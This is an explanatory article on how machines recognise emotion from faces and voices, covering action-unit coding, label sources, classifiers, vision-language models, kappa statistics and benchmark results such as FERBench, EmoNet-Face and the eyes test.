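# The limits of machine recognition of human emotional expression

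## What emotion recognition means and how machines do it

Emotion recognition is the task of naming or rating an emotion from outward signs, such as a face, a voice, a posture or a choice of words. People do it all day, mostly without noticing. Engineers have been writing software to do it since the early 1990s, first for photographs of faces and later for video and sound. Proposed uses now include robots that adapt to a frustrated co-worker and systems that monitor pain in intensive care patients.

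A person at a workbench scowls at a screw because it is small and the light is poor. The scowl uses the muscles that pull the brows down and together. Onlookers may well see anger, though the person may be absorbed and not cross at all. Which muscles moved, what onlookers see, what the person feels and why they scowled are four separate questions, and a machine can get one right and another wrong.

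Lowered brows are especially ambiguous. In *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections*, Hopf, Buchheim and colleagues (2025) note that they can accompany anger, irritation, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort, triumph in a contest and conversational emphasis, among other things. *The face of control* cites Darwin's remark that people of all cultures frown when puzzled.

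Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, used video of people building and painting a wooden bird feeder while a robot fetched their materials. In one clip, an onlooker saw concentration, with some concern and slight anxiety. A conventional emotion classifier labelled the same clip "neutral". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), described the person as concentrating, with no strong emotion. The comparison did not include the person's own account, so it cannot show whether they were anxious.

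The displayed expression is what a person's face, voice or body shows, whatever the person feels. The perceived emotion is the one observers attribute to that display. The felt emotion is the one the person actually has, which researchers usually measure by asking the person.

Some people also cite limits in this ability as a reason not to expect serious, large-scale harm from AI, including loss of human control, within the next few years. Anyone who makes that argument has to say which of the four questions machines fail at.

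### Coding the movement

Only the question about muscles can be answered without mentioning emotion. The standard method is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It breaks visible movement into action units, each corresponding to a particular facial muscle or group of muscles. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks, and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A trained coder marks which units are present in a photograph or video frame and how strong each one is.

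Campolo, in *Labels and Emotions*, a history of how this research became connected with machine learning, quotes Ekman's 1992 estimate that people with about 100 hours of training took an hour to code a minute of film by hand. Software has since taken over part of this coding. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence on faces and feelings, report that automated coders matched human experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed faces. In a 2017 contest among 38 algorithms, accuracy on everyday pictures was below 83%.

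Getting from action units to an emotion requires a table that matches the two, which someone has to supply. One widely used scheme defines anger as units 4 (brows lowered), 5 (upper lids raised), 7 (lids tightened) and 23 (lips tightened). Another list defines confusion as 4 and 7 with a tilt of the head. A person squinting at a screw also produces 4 and 7, two of the four units for anger.

### Where the right answers come from

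Any system that names emotions needs labeled examples, both to learn from and for scoring. A label can be a word, such as "angry", or a pair of numbers. The usual pair is valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal (some researchers call it activation), which runs from calm to excited. *Facial Expression Editing with Continuous Emotion Labels* (2020) describes AffectNet, a very large collection of face photographs in which each scale goes from −1 to 1 and annotators set both values at once by clicking a point in a two-dimensional space. The numbers capture shades that a single word misses, but they also lose distinctions, such as the one between anger and fear, which are both unpleasant and highly aroused.

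Labels come from three main places, and "correct" means something different for each.

Researchers label a posed photograph with the emotion they asked the person to show, such as anger. In 1969, Ekman and his colleagues started with 3,000 posed photographs and kept those they judged to show a single pure emotion. They then had people in the United States, Brazil, Japan, Papua New Guinea and elsewhere pick one of six emotion words for each photograph. This is a forced choice, a test in which the answer must come from a fixed list. A correct answer identifies the emotion the person in the photograph was trying to show, which that person may not have felt.

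People in photographs from the internet were not told which emotion to show, and nobody can go back and ask them what they felt. Annotators therefore judge the emotion from the image, and an answer counts as correct if it matches their judgment. Annotators often disagree, however. According to *AffectNet* (2017), two trained annotators who labelled the same 36,000 images chose the same category for only 60.7% of them. They agreed more on valence than on arousal, probably because it is hard to tell from a still picture how worked up someone is. *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021), in which a different group re-rated some of the images, also found very high agreement on valence but only moderate agreement on arousal. Many datasets then keep only the majority's choice, so a face that looks nearly as disgusted as angry is labelled only as angry.

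Self-report is the remaining source and the only one meant to measure felt emotion directly. But people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some cannot put their feelings into words. Self-reports also differ from observers' reports, sometimes drastically. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost measured this gap for speech in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026). They trained a model on podcast clips that listeners had rated for arousal, then tested it on monologues rated by both outside observers and the speakers themselves. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model scored 0.48 against the observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own.

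The model's flaws explain little of that drop, because the outside raters and the speakers did not agree about arousal on those monologues either (−0.04). Even a perfect imitation of the raters would have failed the second test. On valence, the raters and speakers agreed moderately, at about 0.3. In another dataset agreement was much higher, 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal, but those speakers were acting and rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which puts them partly in the position of an audience.

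Some datasets now collect several kinds of label. *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication* (2025), for example, introduces a set of simulated dialogues with 73 participants that records expressed, perceived and felt emotion separately. Most datasets don't do this, and no instrument can supply the missing labels. Barrett and colleagues found no measurement of the body or brain that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another, so every label depends on somebody's judgement. The accuracy that papers report therefore measures agreement with the instructions given to the person posing, with onlookers' judgements or with the person's own account.

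### Two theories of what a face expresses

Basic emotion theory holds that a small set of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, have characteristic expressions that people share across cultures. Real expressions vary around these prototypes, and the theory attributes larger departures to separate processes, such as social rules about which emotions people may show. Under this theory, a scowl of concentration resembles an angry expression but has a cause other than anger.

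Constructionist theory holds that the brain constructs each emotion from context and past experience, so its expression varies across people and situations. An angry person may scowl, smile or stare blankly. On this view, the variation is part of how emotion works, and a scowl has no default meaning that other factors could obscure.

The dispute bears on what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, the step from a visible movement back to a hidden state. A user of emotion software wants to know p(anger | scowl), the probability that a scowling person is angry, which differs from p(scowl | anger), the probability that an angry person scowls. Even if every angry person scowled, a scowl would be poor evidence of anger in a workshop where people also scowl in concentration. If basic emotion theory is roughly right, better measurement of faces should bring a machine much closer to identifying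 felt emotion. A machine that has only the face lacks much of the information it needs if the constructionists are right, no matter how accurately it measures facial movements. The evidence so far partly supports each side, since people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

Basic emotion theory suited computer science very well, whatever its merits as psychology. Campolo points out that Ekman's experiments already had the form of a machine-learning problem, with a photograph as input and one word from a short list as output. Engineers could adopt the format almost unchanged.

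### How a trained classifier works

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. *Understanding Naturalistic Facial Expressions with Deep Learning and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bian, Küster and colleagues, 2023) reviews five software toolkits for analyzing faces, all of which follow much the same sequence of steps.

The program first locates the face in the picture. It then finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. LibreFace, an open-source toolkit, uses 468 of these points. Finally, the program shifts, rotates and scales the face into a standard position, so that a tilted head is not mistaken for a change of expression.

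Next the system converts the pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the face. In older systems, engineers designed these features by hand, such as counts of the edges running in each direction within each small patch. Newer systems use a deep neural network, whose layers learn features from raw images. Learned features are more reliable when the light is bad, the head is turned or a hand covers part of the face.

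The last step turns features into an answer. For categories, the network computes one score per word and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Shou, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning*, write the choice as

ŷ = argmax P(y | z; θ)

where z stands for the features, θ for the network's adjustable weights, and ŷ for whichever label y has the highest probability. If the task is valence and arousal, the final layer outputs two numbers instead. Some products take a detour through action units. Affdex 2.0, a commercial program, adds up weighted evidence from the units it detects, and units that contradict an emotion count against it: lowered lip corners reduce the score for happiness.

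The weights come from training. Campolo describes a toy example from a 1992 report that Ekman wrote with computer scientists. A photograph of 30 by 30 pixels becomes 900 brightness values, which pass through a network with random weights, so the first output is meaningless. The program compares the output with the label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many faces until the errors level off. The labels in the example were "male" and "female", but the same method works for action units or emotions.

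Hong and colleagues' classifier, an off-the-shelf program called DeepFace, has seven possible outputs: happy, sad, angry, neutral, surprise, fear and disgust. Concentration is not on the list, and the probabilities of the listed outputs have to add up to one, so a concentrating face, like that of the scowling person at the workbench, is labelled "neutral" at best and "angry" if the brows are low enough. A probability of 0.8 for anger means that the face resembles training pictures labelled "angry", not that there is an 80% chance the person is angry. The Next Web quoted Lisa Feldman Barrett making much the same point, that companies advertising anger detection probably have, at best, algorithms that detect scowling.

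### How a vision-language model works

A vision-language model has no built-in list of emotions. An image encoder, which is a neural network, cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector then maps these vectors into the same space as the tokens of a language model, the word fragments in which it handles text. Shou and colleagues describe connectors ranging from a simple layered network to a module with learned queries that extract the relevant parts of the image. The picture is then, in effect, part of the prompt. The language model computes probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Multimodal models extend the same method to sound and video.

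A user can simply ask a model, "What is the facial expression?" The test is zero-shot if the user gives no worked examples and nobody has trained the model specially for the task. The reply can use any word, including "concentrating", and can cover the bench, the screw and the robot as well as the face. It can also describe things that are not in the picture. Bian and colleagues gave LLaVA-7B, a small open model from 2023, a picture of a woman swinging through the air on a rope. The model inferred excitement and joy, citing her smile and her helmet as evidence, but it had described the helmet wrongly. Current models are far stronger, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence of how a model arrived at its answer.

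Hong and colleagues tested how much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's advantage over DeepFace comes from recognizing emotion better and how much from being free to write sentences. They collected free-text descriptions of 36 clips from 60 onlookers, converted all the texts into vectors, and measured how similar each machine's output was to the onlookers' descriptions, with 1 meaning identical. Gemini scored 0.860 in free text, while DeepFace, combined with a program that lists the objects in view, scored 0.771. When the researchers restricted Gemini to the same format, one of the seven emotion words plus a few objects, its score fell to 0.810. On the emotion word alone, the two systems scored 0.808 and 0.799, a difference that could easily be chance, though a test with so few clips could have missed a real but modest advantage. Much of Gemini's lead in this study came from its wider vocabulary and from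 naming the objects in the scene.

The same study also measured how positive or negative each text sounded, but these results are harder to interpret. The classifier's outputs were on average 0.43 more negative than the onlookers' descriptions, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that it misread concentration. But Gemini's outputs were too positive by a similar amount, 0.46 for the larger version and 0.58 for the smaller.

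### Accuracy, chance and kappa

Accuracy is the share of a machine's answers that match the labels. It means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. Random guessing is right about 14% of the time with seven possible labels and 50% with two. But real collections of faces rarely show each emotion equally often. People smile for cameras, and where most of the labels are "happy", a machine can score well by answering "happy" nearly every time.

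Kappa corrects for this. It measures the agreement between two raters, or between a machine and a set of labels, beyond what their habits of answering would produce by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose a test has 100 faces, 90 with the label "happy" and 10 with the label "angry", and the results are these:

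| | Label: happy | Label: angry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine: happy | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Machine: angry | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The machine matches the label on 88 + 2 = 90 of the 100 faces, so its accuracy is 90%. The agreement expected by chance is the share of faces the machine calls "happy" times the share labeled "happy", plus the same product for "angry", which gives 0.96 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.868. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or about 0.24. The machine found only two of the ten angry faces. A program that answered "happy" to every picture would also be 90% accurate, but its kappa would be 0.

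The same problem affects human judges, and Barrett and colleagues warn that someone who calls most faces angry will seem good at spotting anger. It probably also inflates the accuracy scores of software that codes action units. In the 2017 contest where accuracy was just under 83%, the algorithms scored below 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reported movements that were real with the share of real movements that the software found. Most action units are absent from most faces, and accuracy, unlike F1, gives credit for every correct "absent".

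Kappa does not improve the human labels that a machine is scored against. For *Chehre* (2026), a collection of 2,111 short videos of people making expressions in response to emojis, about 30 students watched each clip and chose the labels that fitted best. Their agreement on the first choice was 0.305, measured with a statistic related to kappa that handles many raters. A machine with a kappa of 0.3 against any one of those students would be doing roughly as well as another student.

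## Benchmarks of still faces

A benchmark for emotion recognition is a fixed set of labelled pictures, and a machine's score measures how closely its answers match the labels. The best general vision-language models of 2025 chose the labelled emotion about six times in ten on photographs from the internet and from films. Some models of the same period did much better on posed studio photographs. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary of one such study, reports an accuracy of 86% and a kappa of 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The same model scored 23% on the internet and film photographs. The pictures, the labels and the way researchers ask the question each explain part of a gap like that.

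### General models on photographs

In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 general models on FERBench, a collection of 11,072 pictures. They used only the test portions of four older datasets, to reduce the risk that a model had been trained on them. In this forced-choice test, each model received a picture, an instruction to act as an expert in facial expressions, and a list of words to choose from. Random guessing would score 12.5% to 14.3%.

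*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes three of the four datasets: RAF-DB comes from Flickr, AffectNet comes from three search engines, and FERPlus consists of grey images only 48 pixels wide, with ten crowd workers judging each one. The fourth, SFEW 2.0, contains film stills, according to *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026).

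| Dataset | Best general model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same model after further training (UniFER-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 78.7% (InternVL3-38B) | 62.7% | 88.7% |
| FERPlus | 72.3% (LLaVA-Next-Llama3-8B) | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| AffectNet | 50.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 35.7% | 48.5% |
| SFEW 2.0 | 48.0% (LLaVA-Next-34B) | 44.6% | 52.7% |
| All pictures | 61.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 53.8% | 68.8% |

Model size made little difference. InternVL3 scored 60.6% overall with 8 billion parameters and 57.8% with 78 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning did not help either in the one case that allows a comparison. QVQ-72B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2-VL-72B, scored a point lower than the original.

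The emotion shown mattered far more. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.82 for happiness, 0.49 for anger, 0.43 for fear and 0.09 for contempt. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models were trained on fewer examples of the rarer expressions. Consistent with this, 41% of the faces in their own training set were happy and 3% were contemptuous.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored about 23%, mostly because they answered "neutral". Zhang and colleagues think the two models could not extract enough information from blurry images. They may be right, but 18 other models scored higher on the same images, and film stills and Flickr photographs are not all blurry. The models may also have avoided judging a stranger's face, or the images may not have reached them intact. On AffectNet, GPT-4o scored 12.7%, almost exactly the 12.5% a program would get by always giving the same answer if eight labels were equally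 common. That score probably reflects a fault in the test, or a company's policy, more than what GPT-4o can recognize.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) reports accuracies from 44% to 68% for five purpose-built classifiers on AffectNet's 4,000 validation images. All five had been trained on AffectNet. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 50.5% without any such training, which falls inside that range.

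### What further training added

Zhang and colleagues then took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model with an overall score of 53.8%, and trained it further on faces. They call the result UniFER-7B.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate written reasoning. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a picture, its correct label and a few rules, for example that anger goes with frowning, wide-open eyes and downturned corners of the mouth. Gemini then wrote a chain of observations leading to that label. After discarding malformed texts, wrong answers and blurry pictures, the team had 229,394 examples. This stage raised accuracy to 67.0%.

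The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to the same question and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earned one point for the correct emotion and one for the required format. The program compared each answer's reward R with the others in its group:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive A makes the answer more likely in future and a negative A makes it less likely. Accuracy rose another 1.8 points, to 68.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the imitation stage.

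The improvement was also uneven. UniFER-7B gained 26 points on RAF-DB but remained slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on AffectNet. It may have partly learned how the people who label these datasets use words like "disgust" and "fear", which is more useful on the test than elsewhere.

UniFER-7B's explanations are long and sound careful. In one example it describes the eyebrows, then the downturned corners of the mouth, and correctly labels the expression as sadness, where several larger models answered "neutral". But it was trained on explanations that Gemini wrote after being given the answer, and the reward in the second training stage depended only on the final answer and the format. Neither stage tested whether an explanation matched the way the model reached its answer.

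### Forty emotions and four experts

Seven or eight words leave out much of what people see in faces. *EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with 40 categories, including relief, pride, longing, bitterness, fatigue and concentration. To develop them, the researchers scanned the *Handbook of Emotions*, used GPT-4 to extract candidate words, and worked with psychologists to group 170 terms into the 40 categories.

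The pictures were made with image generators and show no real people. The team controlled the mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups through the prompts, and kept the backgrounds plain. One prompt was for a close-up of a 70-year-old Hispanic or Latino woman who seems to experience triumph. The test set, EmoNet-Face-HQ, contains 2,500 of these portraits.

The team recruited people with psychology degrees through a freelancing site to label the portraits. Four of them rated each portrait on all 40 categories, from 0 (absent) to 7 (strongest intensity). A single portrait can therefore be rated as showing some amusement, a lot of relief and no anger. The word in the prompt is not treated as the correct answer.

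These experts often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.58 for elation and 0.46 for anger. It was −0.02 for concentration and −0.08 for interest, so agreement on those two was no better than chance. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless raters, which is plausible because the same experts agreed much more on elation.

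Schuhmann and colleagues also trained a specialist model, Empathic Insight Face, and compared it with general models and a commercial product. Its results matched the experts' judgments about as closely as the experts' judgments matched each other. The researchers concluded that general vision-language models "on average do not offer a dependable improvement over random guessing".

That average combines two very different groups of models. Across all 40 categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached weighted kappas of 0.17 and 0.16 in their better runs, within the range of the individual experts (0.13 to 0.22). GPT-4o, Amazon's Nova Pro and several others scored close to zero. Schuhmann and colleagues noticed that results depended heavily on the prompt and acknowledged that general models might eventually overtake their specialist. One possible sign of this is that the specialist's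 first round of training used more than 200,000 portraits labelled by Gemini models.

### Kappa with quadratic weights

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale from 0 to 7. If one expert rates a face 7 for anger and another rates it 6, they nearly agree. Quadratic weighting counts each disagreement as the square of its size, so a difference of one point costs 1 and a difference of seven costs 49. The formula can be written as

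κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same portraits. D_e is the average squared difference after pairing every score from one rater with every score from the other, which is what chance would give.

Suppose two experts rate four portraits for anger. The first gives 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the second gives 0, 0, 1 and 5. The squared differences are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so their mean, D_o, is 0.5. Pairing each of the first expert's scores with each of the second's gives a mean squared difference, D_e, of 7.5. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.5/7.5, or 0.93. If the second expert instead gives the 5 to the third portrait and the 1 to the fourth, D_e stays the same because the scores are the same, but D_o rises to 8.5 because the experts' highest scores now go to different portraits. Weighted kappa drops to −0.13.

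Most categories are absent from most portraits. Even for each of the five emotions on which the experts agree most, only 13% to 28% of their individual ratings are above zero. So weighted kappa here depends heavily on whether a rater notices that an emotion is present at all.

### Exactly 25 emotions

Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, re-examined EmoNet-Face-HQ and found a problem in how the models had been prompted. The zero-shot prompt required a written list of exactly 25 emotions with a rating for each, but also told the model to leave out any emotion it would rate 0. The program discarded any reply with a different number of emotions and asked again, up to 20 times.

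The experts marked an average of about eight emotions per portrait. A model that detected three had to add 22 others it had not detected, and each of these counted as an error if the experts had rated that emotion zero.

The benchmark's published answers include two runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Schuhmann and colleagues tested on the same portraits with different prompts. The first prompt required 25 emotions, and the model named that many every time. Its weighted kappa on the five most reliable categories was −0.001, which is chance level. The second prompt included worked examples and set no fixed number. With it, the model named about five emotions and scored 0.432, nearly the level of the experts. Because the prompts differ in more than the count, the requirement to name 25 may not account for the entire improvement.

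The prompt does not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero with the more lenient prompt. With the stricter prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash did not follow the required count on many portraits and scored 0.527, which is higher than the agreement between two experts on those five categories (0.468).

### Reading probabilities instead of words

A written list loses information even when nobody sets its length. Hallmen and colleagues illustrate this with one portrait and Google's Gemma-4-12B-it, an open model. The model's written reply named ten emotions, with contentment rated highest at 6. It left out elation, which therefore counted as 0, while the four experts rated elation 0, 1, 4 and 4. Readers cannot tell from the reply whether the model nearly included elation or detected none.

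To find out, the researchers asked a separate question for each of the 40 categories: "Does this face express X?" They did not wait for a written answer but read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer begins:

P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

The model gave this portrait a P(yes) of only 0.011 for elation. A program that recorded only the likelier word would have recorded "no". But 0.011 was higher than the model's P(yes) for elation on 84% of the 2,500 portraits, so the model rated this face as fairly elated compared with the others.

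For each emotion, the researchers ranked the portraits by P(yes), ranked the experts' ratings separately, and gave each portrait the expert rating at the same rank. If experts rated an emotion 0 in four-fifths of cases, the lowest four-fifths of the probabilities would become 0 and the rest would become ratings from 1 to 7, in ascending order. The researchers worked out this conversion on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that no portrait's expert ratings were used to convert its own probabilities. They converted ratings taken from written replies the same way.

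The study tested eleven open models with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.6 from 2026. These models are small by current standards, but their weights are public, so researchers can access their probabilities. The main comparison covers the five categories on which experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

| Comparison on the five categories | Weighted kappa |
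|---|---|
| Eleven models, written answers | 0.425 |
| One expert with another expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, probabilities | 0.553 |
| Specialist model (the better of two sizes) | 0.555 |

When their answers were read from probabilities, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. Three of them also beat the better specialist, with no training on the benchmark. For anger, however, the models averaged 0.458, below the experts' average of 0.468.

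About half of the improvement came from asking about one emotion at a time. In another test, on 500 portraits, Hallmen and colleagues asked the model to rate a single emotion from 0 to 7 and used the digit it printed. The average was 0.472, slightly above the experts' 0.454 on those portraits. Using the probabilities of all eight digits raised it to 0.521. Replacing the digits with a yes/no question made almost no difference.

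Asking a chatbot for a list of emotions gives a poorer reading than asking about one emotion at a time. The second method brings a user close to expert agreement using ordinary text answers. Only a developer who can see the model's probabilities, and has a set of expert ratings for converting them, can get the rest of the gain in score.

### How far the re-measurement goes

Models agree with an expert better than experts agree with each other, but this does not show that the models are better judges of faces. Each expert has quirks, such as seeing relief very often or almost never. A rater who gives typical answers will agree fairly well with all of them, perhaps better than any two of them agree with each other.

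Hallmen and colleagues therefore set a harder test, comparing the average of three experts' ratings with the fourth expert's. The weighted kappa was 0.563. Under the same conditions, the models averaged 0.543. Only one model scored clearly above 0.563, and six scored clearly below it.

The five categories are also the favourable ones. Across all 40, two experts agree at only 0.202. The models scored higher than that when the researchers used their output probabilities, though this is a modest achievement, and lower (0.135) when the researchers used their text output. For categories such as interest, the experts agree no better than chance, so there is hardly any expert consensus for a model to match. A low score there could come from a poor model, an ambiguous face or a category that a still face does not show.

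Without the conversion from ranks to ratings, the average gain shrinks from 0.128 to 0.021, and only two models remain clearly above expert agreement. The conversion adds information the models lack about how often experts use each number. Putting one expert's ratings through the same conversion raised that expert's agreement with the others only to 0.476, so it does not help all raters equally. Models seem to rank faces well but use the scale poorly. Four of the eleven models also depended on the researchers starting the reply with the word "Answer", and three of these would otherwise have begun with something other than yes or no.

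An image generator draws what it has learned to associate with a word such as "triumph". Vision-language models have learned from similar pictures and captions, so they may recognize emotions more accurately in generated portraits than in real ones, though nobody has shown this for this benchmark.

Hallmen and colleagues also tested the models on FACES, a database of 2,052 studio photographs in which 171 real people pose anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. Reading the models' probabilities instead of their words raised accuracy by an average of three percentage points. Six models improved, two got worse, and the results for three were inconclusive. With the neutral faces removed, accuracy fell slightly on average. The models had to choose one emotion, and only one answer was right, so the finer gradations that had helped on the portraits did not count. The large gain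 on the portraits therefore remains untested on real faces with graded ratings.

The first verdict still needs correcting, because many general models do far better than chance on these portraits. The original prompt hid this for at least one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even small open models hold enough information to match a typical expert on the clearer emotions.

### Errors in the labels

A model can also be marked wrong for a correct answer when the label itself is wrong. AffectNet's two annotators agreed 61% of the time, so many of its labels would change if a different person had assigned them. The best general model's score of 50.5% on AffectNet looks less poor beside that figure, though the annotators saw a different selection of images and had a longer list of options.

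Removing doubtful images can raise a score without any change in the model. EmoNet, a classifier unrelated to EmoNet-Face, has a widely cited accuracy of 75% on AffectNet. Hallmen, Kampa and André traced this number to a cleaned set of 2,733 images. On all 4,000 images, the same classifier scored 59%. The 75% figure also relied on a mirrored copy of each image, so cleaning does not explain the full difference of about 16 points. The removed images may also have been hard as well as badly labelled.

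In August 2026 the consultancy AIMultiple tested 12 more recent models on 70 photographs. It showed each model every photograph five times and asked it to label the photograph with one of seven words. AIMultiple lists scores from 51% for GLM-5V Turbo to 67% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with Claude Fable 5 at 63%. Overall, the models recognized happiness 89% of the time, fear 38% and anger 22%.

Three of the photographs never received an answer that matched their label, in 60 attempts each. For one labeled "anger", the models answered "sadness" 59 times. All 12 models also contradicted the labels of two more photographs. Similar models can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove the labels wrong, but it is a good reason to re-examine the photographs. Even if all five labels are wrong, a perfect model could still score 93%, and label errors of this kind cannot explain most of the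 shortfall.

Bad labels could matter much more for anger. The test had only ten photographs for each of the seven emotions, so two or three bad labels would badly distort the result. AIMultiple took the photographs from a public collection but does not explain how they were labelled, and it gives no human score on the same photographs. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable, and nine of the 12 models changed rank when the company repeated the whole test. The results suggest that recent commercial models still miss many labels on ordinary photographs, but the 22% for anger is too uncertain to serve as a general estimate.

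The company did repeat the test without the pictures, a precaution that FERBench could have used. Most models then scored no better than guessing and two declined to answer, so the images had evidently reached them in the main test. An earlier version of the test had a problem with getting images to the models. Those called through one online service scored 7% to 21%, while those called directly scored 51% to 63%. GPT-4o's 23% on FERBench is close to the faulty scores.

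### From one set of faces to another

The labels in these benchmarks do not record what people felt, so a high score shows only that a machine can name an expression as onlookers would, or as the person posing intended. Evidence from trained classifiers suggests that this ability carries over poorly to new faces.

In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five classifiers on the FACES photographs, which none of them had been trained on. A version of QCS, a recent design, that was trained on RAF-DB scores 92.5% on RAF-DB's test images. It scored 77.7% on young adults in FACES, even though these are clear, well-lit studio pictures. When Wang left a margin around the face equal to 30% of its width, accuracy on young adults fell by 44 points and the program recognized none of the happy faces. Versions trained on AffectNet lost only about five points.

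Children's faces present a similar difficulty. Hallmen, Kampa and André found that five classifiers scored 66% to 96% on posed studio pictures of children and 49% to 64% on a more varied collection. All five tended to mistake fear for surprise, and they did much worse on faces with an open mouth. Surprise is usually shown with an open mouth, and the training images probably included too few open mouths with other expressions.

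Both studies found that much of the loss arises in the last step, where a network turns its features into a word. Hallmen, Kampa and André kept the features fixed and trained only a new final layer on children's faces. Accuracy on children it had not seen rose from 48–66% to 75–91%. In the EmoNet-Face study, too, the models held more information than their answers conveyed. A poor benchmark score is therefore an unreliable guide to what a system could do after a modest adjustment.

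A high average accuracy can hide a serious fault, however. The best of Wang's five classifiers, a version of QCS trained on AffectNet, correctly identified the expressions on 92% of young faces and 78% of older ones. Human raters, choosing among the same six expressions, scored 85% and 76%. The program was therefore at least as accurate as people in both age groups, yet it recognized only a third of the older adults' neutral faces and classified most of the others as sad or angry. People also found older faces harder, but not to this degree. The two classifiers trained on AffectNet misread more than half of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters had identified correctly. Because people at rest have neutral faces most of the time, a camera running this program in a care home would often label residents sad or angry when they were merely sitting still.

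## Tests taken by both machines and people

A machine that labels 60% of a set of faces correctly may be bad at reading emotion, or the faces may be hard for anyone to read. Researchers need people's scores on the same faces to tell which. Psychologists already have tests of emotion reading that hundreds or thousands of people have taken, so researchers can give the same tests to a model and compare the scores. The human scores usually come from an earlier study.

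### The eyes test

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test has 36 black-and-white photographs, each showing only the area around a person's eyes. The test-taker chooses one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling, so guessing would give about nine correct answers. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, which describes an early trial of ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, gives 26 to 30 as the normal range and treats a score below 22 as a sign of significant impairment. A newer multiracial version has 37 colour photographs and easier vocabulary.

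In *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the original and multiracial versions of the test 100 times each in February 2025. They compared its answers with those other researchers had collected from 17,680 people on the original and 9,295 on the multiracial version. GPT-4o averaged 90% on the original, where people averaged 71%, and 83% on the multiracial version, where people averaged 62%.

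Half of the runs were zero-shot. In the other half, the model first saw ten items from the same test with their answers. The zero-shot averages of 89% and 81% are therefore cleaner measures, though the averages with examples were similar.

On the original test, GPT-4o averaged about 32 correct answers out of 36. The human average was just under 26, slightly below the normal range. GPT-4o would have outscored a group at the top of that range by only two or three correct answers.

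A typical run of GPT-4o did about as well as a person in the top 5% on the original test and in the top 10% on the multiracial one. Akben and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the model beat people at every level of ability. They base this on comparing its runs with people's scores percentile by percentile, where GPT-4o was still four points ahead at the 97th. But the runs differ only by chance, so this compares the model's luckiest runs with the most able people. The best people got all 36 photographs right, which no run of GPT-4o did. The paper's tables also conflict, with one giving 84% as the lowest score in the 100 runs and another giving 77% as the 3rd percentile.

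### Groups of people and groups of runs

Akben and colleagues then drew groups of 5 to 90 people at random and took the word chosen most often for each photograph as the group's answer. They did the same with groups of GPT-4o runs.

Groups of people had an estimated accuracy of 99.8% on the original test, compared with 95.9% for groups of GPT-4o runs. On the multiracial version, the estimates were 96.0% and 92.4%. As the groups grew, human accuracy on the original test rose from about 70% to 100%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed.

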